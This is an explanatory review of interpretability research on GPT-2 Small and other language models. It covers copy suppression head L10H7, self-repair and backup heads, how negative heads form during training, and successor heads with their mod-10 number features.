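McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression is "at least" 76.9% of L10H7's role. Their own comparison suggests this claim needs qualification. They computed the same score for every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads scored above 50%, and few of those are negative heads. A good part of L10H7's 76.9% may therefore reflect how permissive the ablation is rather than how well copy suppression describes the head.

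*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides support from outside the original study. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, this method produced features that respond to earlier occurrences of a word and strongly lower that word's logit. According to the weights, L10H7 contributes more to these features than any other head. The method did not start from a task where the head gives the wrong answer, so it is a fairly independent check that the suppression is real.

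The same study examined the ten features most closely linked to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten appeared to belong together in only 14 heads, and the researchers concluded that over 90% of heads do at least two jobs. If that is right, it is unusual for one description to cover a head in GPT-2 Small as well as it covers this one. The researchers warn that ten features are too few to prove that a head has only one job, because others may appear further down the list.

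### When does the head act strongly?

The QK side of the ablation scored 95.2% on its own, but this part of the test is lenient. It uses the model's predictions to choose which earlier tokens to keep, then leaves the head's real attention weights on those tokens unchanged, so it doesn't test whether copy suppression could have predicted the weights themselves.

McDougall and colleagues also recalculated the head's attention to each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector, which reflects how strongly the model was predicting that token. They left the OV side unchanged, and the score fell to 25%. This is the closest test of the simplest version of copy suppression, in which the prediction alone determines the attention, and that version mostly fails.

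In the worst failures, a capitalised word received the most attention nine times as often in the real model as in the recalculation. McDougall and colleagues then let the recalculation use predictions of a word's variants as well as the word itself, and fitted a multiplier and a constant for every token in the vocabulary to adjust its attention score. With these changes, which added about 100,000 fitted numbers, the recalculation's score rose to 61% on text that they had not used for fitting. Of the 6,000 cases they checked, 57 were still far off, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. The names-only account was wrong about what the head can suppress, but L10H7 does seem to favour words that look like names, and the prediction alone does not explain why.

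Something in the residual stream besides the prediction must therefore influence the queries. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the component of each query along the attended token's unembedding vector, attention dropped considerably in many cases. The part they removed is perpendicular to that vector, and they do not know what it represents. It tends to matter most where the prediction also matters, which suggests that it helps with copy suppression. On IOI sentences, the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 supply both parts, and the perpendicular part contributes slightly more than the prediction to L10H7's preference for the right name.

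The keys have a similar but smaller problem, because the effective embedding is only an approximation. A more realistic embedding, taken from a run where every head could attend only to the current token and the start of the text, cut the median loss of attention from 0.09 to 0.06.

McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain precisely when, or how much, copy suppression is active in different contexts. The QK table ranks tokens against each other but does not give the amount of attention, which determines how many points the head takes off. An undated online review, *Case Study*, points out the same gap, and notes that the study relies on one kind of ablation and reports no confidence intervals. It also claims that nobody has tested whether a stronger copying signal produces stronger suppression, which is not quite right. On an IOI example, McDougall and colleagues added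 more and more of L9H9's output to the queries of L10H7 and L11H10, and both heads' attention scores for the right name rose steadily. The same happened when they added only the part of that output that predicts the name. They did not run this test on ordinary text, where a model has to repeat some words and avoid repeating others.

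## Does copy suppression appear in other tasks, other models and earlier in training?

Most of the evidence so far concerns L10H7, a single head in a small model from 2019. If copy suppression is a general mechanism, it should also explain behaviour that researchers have described under other names, and other models should have heads that do the same thing. Some theories of why these heads form also imply an order in which they should appear, which can be checked using copies of a model saved at different points in training.

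### Anti-induction heads

While studying induction heads in 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found some heads with the opposite effect, which lower the score of the token that followed the same text earlier. If a story has already mentioned "Dursley", such a head lowers the score of "ley" after "D" and "urs". Olsson and colleagues called them "anti-copying prefix search" heads, and McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

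Induction heads in earlier layers have already raised the score of "ley", so the model is about to repeat a token from the text. A copy suppression head attends to the earlier "ley" and lowers its score, whatever came before it. The head doesn't need to compare the latest words with earlier text to find a match, as its original name suggests it does.

McDougall and colleagues tested this idea by giving heads in several families of models two scores, each measuring how much the head directly lowers the logit of the correct token. The correct token is the next one in a repeated sequence of random tokens for the anti-induction score, and the correct name in an IOI sentence for the copy suppression score. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive, and L10H7 ranked highest on both.

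The result is informative because the two tasks have little in common. A head that relied on names or grammar would do nothing on random tokens, and one that searched for matching text would fail on the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The earlier "to" is followed by "the", so the search would lead to "the" instead of "Mary".

For most of the heads, though, the scores are weaker evidence than the tests on L10H7. They measure what a head does to the right token, not why it attends there, and the correlation covers only heads that lower the right token on both tasks. A head could in principle do this for a different reason on each task, but for L10H7 the evidence from its weights and from web text makes that unlikely.

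McDougall and colleagues conclude that studying a head on a narrow task can make it seem to rely on details of that task when it actually follows a more general rule. Both earlier names for these heads reflected such details, one referring to people's names and the other to a search for repeats.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why removing a head can do less damage than its normal contribution suggests. If L10H7 suppresses whatever earlier heads copy, removing those heads leaves it with nothing to suppress. The model loses both the copying and the suppression, so the net damage is smaller.

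Here is an example with invented numbers for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

| Component | Normal contribution | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 4.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Backup heads | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Without self-repair, the total would have dropped to −0.5, but later components recovered 3.3 points. The negative heads contributed 1.3 of those points (39%) because they stopped lowering the score of "Mary".

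I chose the numbers to match the real result. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$), and defined its share of self-repair as

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. The denominator is a net total, so any component that makes things worse after the removal shrinks it and inflates the other shares. It is also not quite clear which heads they removed. The text refers to all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the third, L10H0, appears in the same figure among the later components.

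To check that the 39% is copy suppression, they replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with its value on sentences with three unrelated names. Normally, the negative heads attend mostly to "Mary". After the replacement, the gap between their attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. So in this task, the name movers' output accounts for nearly all of the negative heads' extra attention to the correct name.

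The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 lowers the model's prediction of a word, L11H10 attends to that word less, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. This explains why Wang and colleagues saw little change when they removed either head alone from their circuit but a large change when they removed both. On web text, McDougall and colleagues found that the route through L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss, although the route had little effect on the KL divergence.

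#### Backup heads

Much of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which start copying the right name when the name movers are gone. They differ from negative heads in both halves of the mechanism:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to it more | Lowers its score |
| Backup head | Attends to it less | Raises its score |

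Removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress the right name less and the backup heads copy it more. McDougall and colleagues looked for this pattern in the weights. They multiplied each name mover's OV matrix by the QK matrix of each later head, which shows how copying a name changes the later head's attention to it. They then ranked 141 names by the resulting attention score. As expected, the copied name ranked near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

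The signal that the backup heads respond to is still unclear. Removing the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output should change their behaviour if they respond to the model's prediction of "Mary", but it made little difference to most of them. Adding more of that direction to the backup heads' queries did not reliably reduce their attention to "Mary" either, although the same change clearly affected the negative heads. The signal must therefore come mostly from some other part of the name movers' output, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify.

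The 39% figure also applies only to one task in one model. Early results from other models show similar behaviour with different details. In one of Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers made one head suppress the correct name less, as expected of a copy suppression head. But in the normal run, that head attended equally to "Mary" and the second "John", unlike L10H7.

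#### Correction between neighbouring layers

More recent work suggests that later parts of a model undo earlier ones even when no part has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the direction of each layer's total contribution to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of neighbouring layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Those of layers further apart generally do not. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

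Like copy suppression, this should cause some self-repair, because a layer with nothing to correct would stop correcting. But the mechanism is different, since it involves whole layers, including feed-forward layers that cannot look back at earlier tokens, and each layer always responds to the one directly before it. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where copy suppression is strongest. Both mechanisms complicate ablations in much the same way, because a component's measured importance depends on what later components do when it is removed.

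### Other models

GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, provides the clearest evidence that the mechanism exists in other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on its 384 heads, checking whether each head attends most to the word the model is predicting. The two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on IOI. Two heads picked at random would both be in that group about once in 25,000 tries. But GPT-2 Medium, like GPT-2 Small, has tied embeddings, which make the test easier to pass.

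They also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind. Pythia has no tied embeddings and was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might encourage it to develop components that can replace each other. So copy suppression doesn't require tied embeddings or dropout.

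The 2024 version of the study extends the comparison to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. McDougall and colleagues report that heads of this kind exist across model sizes and architectures, but are weaker in larger models. They also report that the mechanism behind IOI does not carry over to larger models, so someone who began with IOI in Llama-2 might never have found these heads. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of copy suppression outside GPT-2 Small.

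#### Head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues found a different sort of suppressing head when they reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They call head 19.1 a negative mover head because it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. On a prompt ending "John gave a drink to", it attends only to the second "John" and so lowers the score of the wrong name. It contributes more to the model's preference for the right name than any other head.

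Copy suppression does not explain this well. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name higher on all 1,000 prompts, and several heads in layers 15 to 18 have already copied that name before layer 19. A head that attended to whichever name the model was predicting would attend mostly to "Mary". It also should not distinguish between the two mentions of "John", since a key based on the word alone would be the same for both. Head 19.1 must respond to something else, probably whether the name has occurred before.

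In a puzzle about the colours of objects, GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours in the final question, so it is about to repeat a word, which should activate a copy suppression head. Yet head 19.1 keeps most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, usually a sign that a head is inactive, and typically gives the colours less than 5%. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to the two wrong colours, the model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%.

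Head 19.1 therefore resembles L10H7 in what it adds to the residual stream, but the two heads attend for different reasons. Calling both heads "negative" obscures this difference. In GPT-2 Small, the term referred to heads that lower the logit of the right answer, while 19.1 lowers the logit of a wrong one.

#### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of copy suppression in a model from 2025 or 2026, although there could easily be one in the appendix of a paper on another topic. Several recent studies describe related behaviour.

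*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that help to lower the score of the original answer when a prompt contains a negation. Restoring the heads' outputs to their values on the prompt without the negation shifted the gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. For one head, L31H13, restoring only what it takes from the answer's own tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable. This is similar to the suppression step of copy suppression. The contrast with random heads was weaker in the 4-billion-parameter version, at 29.5% against 12.0%. These experiments do not establish whether the heads attend to the answer because the model is about to give it or because of the negation.

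Models also have to avoid repetition when they list several answers to one question. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that attention in later layers lowers the scores of answers the model has already given. Most heads contributed moderately both to this and to raising the scores of new answers, and heads that did more of one tended to do more of the other. Even if these models do something like copy suppression, they may not have a dedicated head for it.

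### Why do negative heads form?

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what L10H7 does and offer only speculation about why training produces such a head. They propose three theories:

- **Overconfidence.** Negative heads form because they help the model hedge, as Wang and colleagues guessed.
- **Naive copying.** Negative heads form to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily.
- **Tied embeddings.** Negative heads form to cancel the tendency of models with tied embeddings to repeat the current word, though this can't explain the ones in Pythia.

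The main evidence for the overconfidence theory comes from entropy and calibration. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Most heads reduce it, but L10H7 increases it more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out. McDougall and colleagues measured calibration with a score that is 0 when a model's confidence matches its accuracy and 1 when the model is always certain. L10H7 lowers this score, while most other heads raise it.

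The reported switch to underconfidence after removing L10H7 conflicts with the theory that this head reduces overconfidence, because removing it should then make the model more overconfident. The entropy result suggests that the reported direction is wrong, so the switch shouldn't count as support for the theory.

Even the correct direction would not settle the matter, since better calibration could be a side effect of suppressing wrongly copied words. The finding that L10H7 hardly suppresses words like "of" and "the" does not settle it either, because, as McDougall and colleagues point out, all three theories predict it.

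The reason a head formed may also differ from what it does in the finished model. The direct way to distinguish the theories is to watch the heads develop during training. To test the overconfidence theory, McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether the wrong words that a newly formed head suppresses already had very high probabilities. For naive copying, they suggest checking whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying by other heads. For tied embeddings, the check is whether the head attends to the current word early in training.

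*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) follows training in very small models that learn to sort lists. At first, two heads divide the vocabulary between them. One then covers less and less of it and eventually switches to suppressing the tokens that the other copies. The researchers concluded that this helps to calibrate the copying head, which favours the first theory. But the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot be correcting a prediction it receives from the other, and it meets the definition of copy suppression only in its effect.

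### Copying before suppression in Pythia

EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each Pythia model during training, so researchers can study how a behaviour develops. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks accuracy on the IOI task across these copies. At first, a model chooses between "Mary" and "John" at about chance level. Within the first 3,000 of 143,000 training steps, accuracy falls well below 50%, so the model is favouring the repeated name. Accuracy then recovers to nearly 100%.

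The models were improving at language in general during this period. For the 160-million-parameter version, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine retrained versions with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, but it was small in absolute terms. At the lowest point, the model gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts it gave some other token the highest probability.

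#### What causes the dip

Dahiya and Blondin attribute much of the dip to heads that copy the repeated name. They selected such heads on one set of prompts, then tested the same heads on prompts with other names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

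That result alone does not show that the heads copy names, because they might raise the score of "John" for some other reason. So the researchers changed only the information that the heads read at the first "John", substituting another name and leaving the second "John" unchanged. In the 160M model, the score of "John" fell by 2.0 points and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The heads' output follows the name at the position they read from, as copying requires.

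They then found the head that contributes most to the right answer at the end of training and traced it back through earlier stages. The table shows the results for the three models.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Its attention to the second "John" at the lowest point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Its attention to the second "John" after training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
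| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same, with the mature head transplanted | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference after training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The transplant copied the head's final weights into the model at its lowest point and changed nothing else. This made each model prefer the right name on average. Transplanting eight random heads recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just strengthen its existing one.

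Dahiya and Blondin found the same order in two versions of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers trained separately. Replacing the head that would become the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, while replacing it after training lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one version and 1.5 in the other. In one version this head happens to be L10H7, but the number has no significance because heads take on roles independently in each training run.

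#### Is the suppressing head doing copy suppression?

The order fits the naive copying theory, which predicts that heads that suppress copying become useful only once the model copies. This would be good evidence about copy suppression if the mature Pythia heads performed it, but several things suggest they may not.

A copy suppression head attends to the word that the model is about to repeat. The mature heads instead attend to the second "John" and lower its score, even though the models strongly prefer "Mary". As with head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium, it is also hard to explain why they attend to the second mention rather than the first. L8H9 gives the second "John" 93% of its attention, which leaves at most 7% for the first, although the word is the same at both positions. L8H9 seems to depend on a sign that the name is a repeat, like the S-inhibition heads in the original IOI circuit. Those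 heads attend to the same position but mainly influence the attention of later heads, whereas L8H9 also lowers the name's score directly.

Another experiment is compatible with this reading. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward layer with its value on a sentence without a repeated name, L8H9's attention to the second "John" dropped from 0.93 to 0.68. But removing the information about the repeat could also weaken an early prediction of "John", which might itself explain the drop. L8H9 is in the ninth of 12 layers, and the copying heads in earlier layers might still favour "John" at that stage, even though the finished model does not. In that case, L8H9's attention could follow the prediction.

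The experiment that McDougall and colleagues ran on L10H7 could separate the two explanations. It would change what the copying heads predict, leave the repeated name in place, and test whether the suppressing head's attention changes to match. If the attention does not change, the Pythia study shows how a model learns to suppress repeated names, and we still don't know when copy suppression develops.

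## What do successor heads do, and how were they found?

A successor head attends to an item in an ordered series, such as "Monday", and raises the score of the next item, "Tuesday". The name comes from *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 and describes much of how these heads work. By then, three smaller studies of different tasks in GPT-2 Small had already come across one of these heads, L9H1.

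### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

The narrowest of these tasks had seven prompts. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and the same sentence with each of the other six days. The model completes all seven correctly. Arthur Conmy, who also worked on the IOI and copy suppression studies, supervised the project.

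Ablating heads one at a time pointed to the wrong head. Removing L10H3 did the most damage, but its output usually favoured the day already in the prompt, so it was copying "Monday" rather than computing the next day. The researchers then applied the logit lens to each head's output and searched for heads that ranked the right day above the other six on every prompt. Only one of the 144 heads, L9H1, did this.

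L9H1 gave the day an average attention weight of only 0.21, and most of its attention went to the token that marks the start of the text. When the researchers forced it to attend only to the day, the model's predictions improved. The word "tomorrow", which is the model's leading prediction after layer 8 on most of the prompts, influences this attention. When the researchers subtracted five times the unembedding vector for "tomorrow" from the stream after layer 8, attention to the day fell to 0.03. Adding the same amount raised it to 0.59.

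To test how little of the model the task requires, the researchers removed nearly all of it. They passed the embedding through the first feed-forward layer (MLP0), gave the result to L9H1 and L10H3 with attention fixed on the day, and converted the two heads' output directly to logits. This got five of the seven days right, and one of the two errors was only a missing space before "Tuesday". Adding the feed-forward layer of layer 9 (MLP9) made all seven correct.

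They had chosen these parts using days alone, so the other series were a fair test. On months, the reduced model's only mistake was answering "Aug" instead of "August" after July. On numbers, an even simpler version without L10H3 or MLP9 got 83 of 100 right, although the full GPT-2 Small does badly on the same prompts even for numbers up to ten. Evidently L9H1 can increment numbers, but the rest of the model often fails to use it.

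### Digits, words and months

The researcher Neel Nanda had included the continuation of common sequences, such as "1 2 3 4" or the days of the week, in a list of 200 open problems in interpretability. L, Nanda and colleagues took up this problem in a 2023 hackathon report, *One is 1*, comparing digits with number words, months, days and letters. They broke each sequence by repeating an item, as in "1 2 3 3", and then restored the output of one head at a time to its value on the intact sequence.

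Restoring L9H1 recovered between 21% and 30% of the lost logit difference for digits, number words, months and days, and no other head recovered more than 15% for any of them. For letters, L9H1 recovered 72%, just behind L10H7, the copy suppression head. Most of L9H1's importance came from its OV circuit. The tokens this circuit favours for a given number often included the next number or a higher one, and the researchers suggested that L9H1 might be a "next" head.

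The report did not find a complete circuit, and its attempt to find a vector that turns a digit into the corresponding word failed. *Successor Heads* later found, using a more careful method, that digits and words do share a representation of position.

#### Does the head or the feed-forward layer do the work?

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found L9H1 independently at about the same time as *Successor Heads*. Their prompts placed a series among other words, such as a list of people born in consecutive months that stops before the last month. They measured a successor score of 87 out of 100 for the head on the numerals 1 to 97. But they argued that MLP9 is largely responsible for finding the next item, and that L9H1 may only boost information or act as a backup. On most of their prompts, the logit lens ranked the right answer first only after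 MLP9. Removing MLP9 from their circuits cut performance by more than 90%, while removing L9H1 cut it by 28% to 43%.

The day study suggests another interpretation of the same observations. In that study, MLP9 mostly moved score from the day in the prompt to the day after it, and Gould and colleagues proposed that its main purpose is to lower a word that earlier heads have copied too strongly. If so, L9H1 could already have raised "Tuesday" while "Monday" still scored higher. The lens would show "Monday" until MLP9 lowered it, so MLP9 would appear to have produced "Tuesday". The experiment on numbers, where L9H1 gave mostly right answers without MLP9, is better evidence that the head can find the next item on its own. It does not show how the two divide the work in the complete model, where both clearly matter.

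### The greater-than circuit

L9H1 also appeared in a study of arithmetic. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They drew the noun from a list of 120 and varied the century and the starting year, leaving out years that GPT-2 treats as a single token.

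If $YY$ is the last two digits of the starting year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$, their main measure was

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y .$$

The score is 1 if the model puts all its probability on later years and −1 if it puts it all on years that are too early. GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817. Its probabilities rise sharply just after the starting year and drop 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars or dynasties in its training text last longer.

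#### Finding the parts

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, with an altered prompt in which the starting year ended in "01". A component that normally raises the scores of years above 32 then raises the scores of years above 01, many of which are wrong, so patching an important component lowers the measure. The feed-forward layers MLP8 to MLP11 and the attention head L9H1 made the largest direct contributions to the logits.

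The feed-forward layers need attention heads to bring them the starting year. Tracing backwards identified L9H1, which supplies MLP9, and six heads in layers 5 to 8, which supply MLP8. When only this circuit received the real year and everything else received "01", the measure was 0.727, or 89% of the model's normal value. When the circuit received "01" and everything else received the real year, the measure fell to −0.366.

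The researchers concluded that the heads identify the starting year and the feed-forward layers (MLPs) do the comparison. According to the logit lens, the heads raise the score of the starting year at the final position. MLP9 and MLP10 then raise the scores of the years above it, and MLP11 raises the scores of roughly the next fifty. MLP8 affects the output mainly through the other three MLPs.

No single neuron in MLP10 can compare two numbers, because the cutoff for ending years has to move with the starting year. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so the starting year can change the size of its contribution but not which ending years it favours. Adding the contributions of the ten most important of MLP10's 3,072 neurons roughly produces the right pattern, and including 100 or 200 makes it sharper.

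The model's representation of the years was harder to identify. In a two-dimensional projection of the input to the feed-forward layers, the starting years lie in order along a curve. Removing those dimensions changed the model's behaviour little, even though the ordering looks like what a comparison would need. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method can extract from the heads' output reduced the measure only to 0.647. Finding numbers neatly ordered in a model's representations is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses them.

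#### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a sentence about a price range. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, and adding MLP7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

When a prompt gives the year a war ended and calls for the year it started, GPT-2 Small uses the same circuit and wrongly favours later years. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats the 32. The researchers place this ability between memorisation and general arithmetic, because it covers several kinds of sentence but does not depend on whether the sentence calls for a larger number.

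This study identified L9H1 but not its general function. It grouped the head with others that pass on the starting year. The task didn't require a finer distinction because every later year counts as correct. A head improves the measure whether it raises "33" after "32" or raises "32" for a later layer to work on. The Monday prompts have only one correct day, so they immediately exposed the difference.

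### Scoring heads without prompts

The day study ended with an observation that made a wider search possible. With a head's attention fixed on "Monday", everything it does to the token is in its OV matrix, so researchers can look for the successor step without running the model on any sentence. *Successor Heads* did this with the table

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

which is the same product that McDougall and colleagues used to show that L10H7 suppresses the words it attends to.

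The column for "Monday" comes from passing that token through the embedding, MLP0, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding in turn. Here are parts of the column for three kinds of head, with invented numbers:

| Token | Copying head | Copy suppression head | Successor head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +6 | −6 | +1 |
| Tuesday | +2 | −2 | +6 |
| Wednesday | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Sunday | +1 | −1 | 0 |

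If the rows and columns list the days in order, a copying head has its largest values on the diagonal and a successor head has them one step below it. Gould and colleagues had seen the successor pattern for L9H1 in their day study, where the head favoured some irrelevant tokens alongside the right day.

*Successor Heads* applies the calculation to eight series: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first" and "second", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head's successor score is the share of these tokens that it maps to the correct next one. The researchers call a head a successor head if its score is above 50%. This threshold is a convention, but heads don't reach it by chance. Using a similar score, Lan and colleagues found an average of 0.46% across all the heads in Llama-2-7B.

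The score covers only the OV half of a head. A head could score well but rarely attend to a day or a number, and L9H1 comes close to this on the Monday prompts. Selecting heads by attention can also give a different answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models of about a billion parameters for heads that attend to the latest item in a series. In two of them, the top candidates gave that item at least 78% of their attention. In the third, from the Pythia family, the top candidate gave it 7% and attended almost entirely to the previous token.

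#### A narrow task or a search?

The discovery of successor heads began with a study of one narrow behaviour involving days of the week. The decisive step was a scan of every head for one property, which the heads ranked highest by ablation did not have. The scan still depended on the task, because it needed prompts with known right answers. The researchers could define the operation "move to the next item" without reference to any sentence only after they had tested months and numbers. A later search through other models found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

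The narrow tasks gave researchers a reason to put the days in order and look one step below the diagonal of a head's table. In principle, someone could have skipped the tasks, computed the table for every head and looked for regularities, but each table has billions of entries, and they would have needed some other reason to look there. Several tasks also led to L9H1, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one template.

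### Position in the series and kind of series

A successor head could work like a dictionary, with a separate entry for each of the nearly 300 tokens in the eight series. *Successor Heads* argues for something more economical, in which the vector for a token is approximately a sum of two parts:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(t)) \;\approx\; v_{\text{position}} + v_{\text{kind}}.$$

On this account, "March" combines a position ("third in its series") with a kind ("month"), and "third" combines the same position with a different kind. The head then has to learn only one operation on positions, which it can apply to both months and number words without changing the kind.

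If the claim is right, adding the position part of "fifth" to the kind part of "March" should give a result that behaves like "May". The researchers fitted a linear map that extracts the position part of a token's vector, and treated the remainder as the kind. Because the map might only reflect the series used to fit it, they also tried it on Roman numerals, which are not among the eight series. The split also worked for Roman numerals, except for I, V and X.

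Those three numerals are also single letters, and "I" is one of the most common words in English. The model probably stores them mainly as letters or as a pronoun, so the map may have little information to extract about their position as numerals. "II" and "VII" have no such competing use. If this is the reason, we learn more from the failures about ambiguous tokens than about the split, but we also learn that the split applies only to tokens the model already treats as members of a series.

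### Mod-10 features

The position part must have some structure of its own, because the series of numbers alone has 200 positions. To find out what it is, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that MLP0 produces for number tokens. The autoencoder approximates each vector $x$ with learned directions $d_k$ and weights $a_k$,

$$x \;\approx\; \hat{x} = b + \sum_k a_k\, d_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0,$$

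where $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total weight:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k .$$

The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so each number is represented as a sum of a few directions. It also favors directions that many numbers share.

The directions that emerged group the numbers by their last digit. The feature $f_7$ is active for 7, 17, 27 and 137, $f_3$ is active for 3, 13 and 23, and so on for all ten digits. The researchers call them mod-10 features, after the remainder when a number is divided by ten. They suit a head that adds one, because the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digit of the number. Ten rules cover every case. $f_0$ leads to a last digit of 1, $f_1$ to 2, and so on up to $f_9$, which leads to 0.

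Sparse autoencoders can produce tidy features that reflect the training penalty more than the model, so the researchers checked this result in two other ways. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a vector, to predict the value of number tokens mod 10. They then applied it to tokens that are not digits, such as number words and months, and it was right for 94 of 102, where guessing would get about ten. Second, they examined individual neurons in MLP0 and found some that also respond to numbers according to their last digit.

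The probe result is surprising because nothing in the probe's training connected "March" with "3". The model must already represent the two in a similar way. But a probe can extract information that the model never uses, which is why Hanna and colleagues had avoided probes in their own study.

### Turning "fifth" into "eighth"

To test whether a successor head uses the mod-10 features, the researchers edited the vectors and watched the head's output. Suppose that the vector for "fifth" is roughly an ordinal-word part plus $f_5$. Subtracting $f_5$ and adding $f_7$, at a suitable scale, gives

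$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{fifth})) - f_5 + f_7 \;\approx\; \text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{seventh})).$$

A successor head that receives this vector should produce "eighth", one step after "seventh".

If the head still produced "sixth" after the edit, it would have to be reading the position from some other part of the vector. If it produced "8", the edit would have damaged the information about the kind of series. Producing "eighth" requires that the feature carries the position, that the head reads it, and that the kind of series survives the edit. The features came from an autoencoder trained only on digits, so success with a word like "fifth" also supports the claim that different series share these features.

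The edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29. Those numbers resemble the training data, so this is mainly a test of whether the head uses the features. The edit worked in 53% of cases for months of the year, well above the one in twelve expected from picking a month at random.

Months should be harder to edit because there are more than ten of them. January and November share $f_1$, and February and December share $f_2$. After an edit that adds $f_1$, that feature alone does not determine whether the head should produce "February" or "December". The information that distinguishes them must be in some other part of the vector, which the edit leaves as it was for the original month.

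### What the features leave out

The same edits fail for days and letters, although successor heads increment both. One possible reason is that few texts number Thursday as 4 or Q as 17, whereas dates often give March as 3, which could lead a model to store the two alike. Days also repeat every seven, so the last digit would give the wrong answer for the step from Sunday to Monday. Since the edits fail, the head has to find the next day or letter by some means other than swapping mod-10 features, and these features explain only part of what the score measures.

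These features are incomplete even for numbers. The numbers 6, 16, 36 and 96 all end in the same digit, so after "35" the features favour them equally. Something else in the vector has to supply the tens digit and change it when 29 becomes 30.

Given a number, successor heads tend to favour larger numbers in general over smaller ones, not only the correct next number. The mod-10 features also cannot explain this bias, since they contain no information about size. The bias would help explain L9H1's direct contribution in the greater-than circuit, where all the larger endings are correct and raising only the next year would be of little use. It might also contribute to the misfires there, because it would wrongly push the model towards later years when the prompt asks when a war began.

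## How widely do successor heads hold?

There is good evidence that many models besides GPT-2 Small have successor heads like L9H1. It is less clear how much of what these heads do is succession, or how much a model depends on it.

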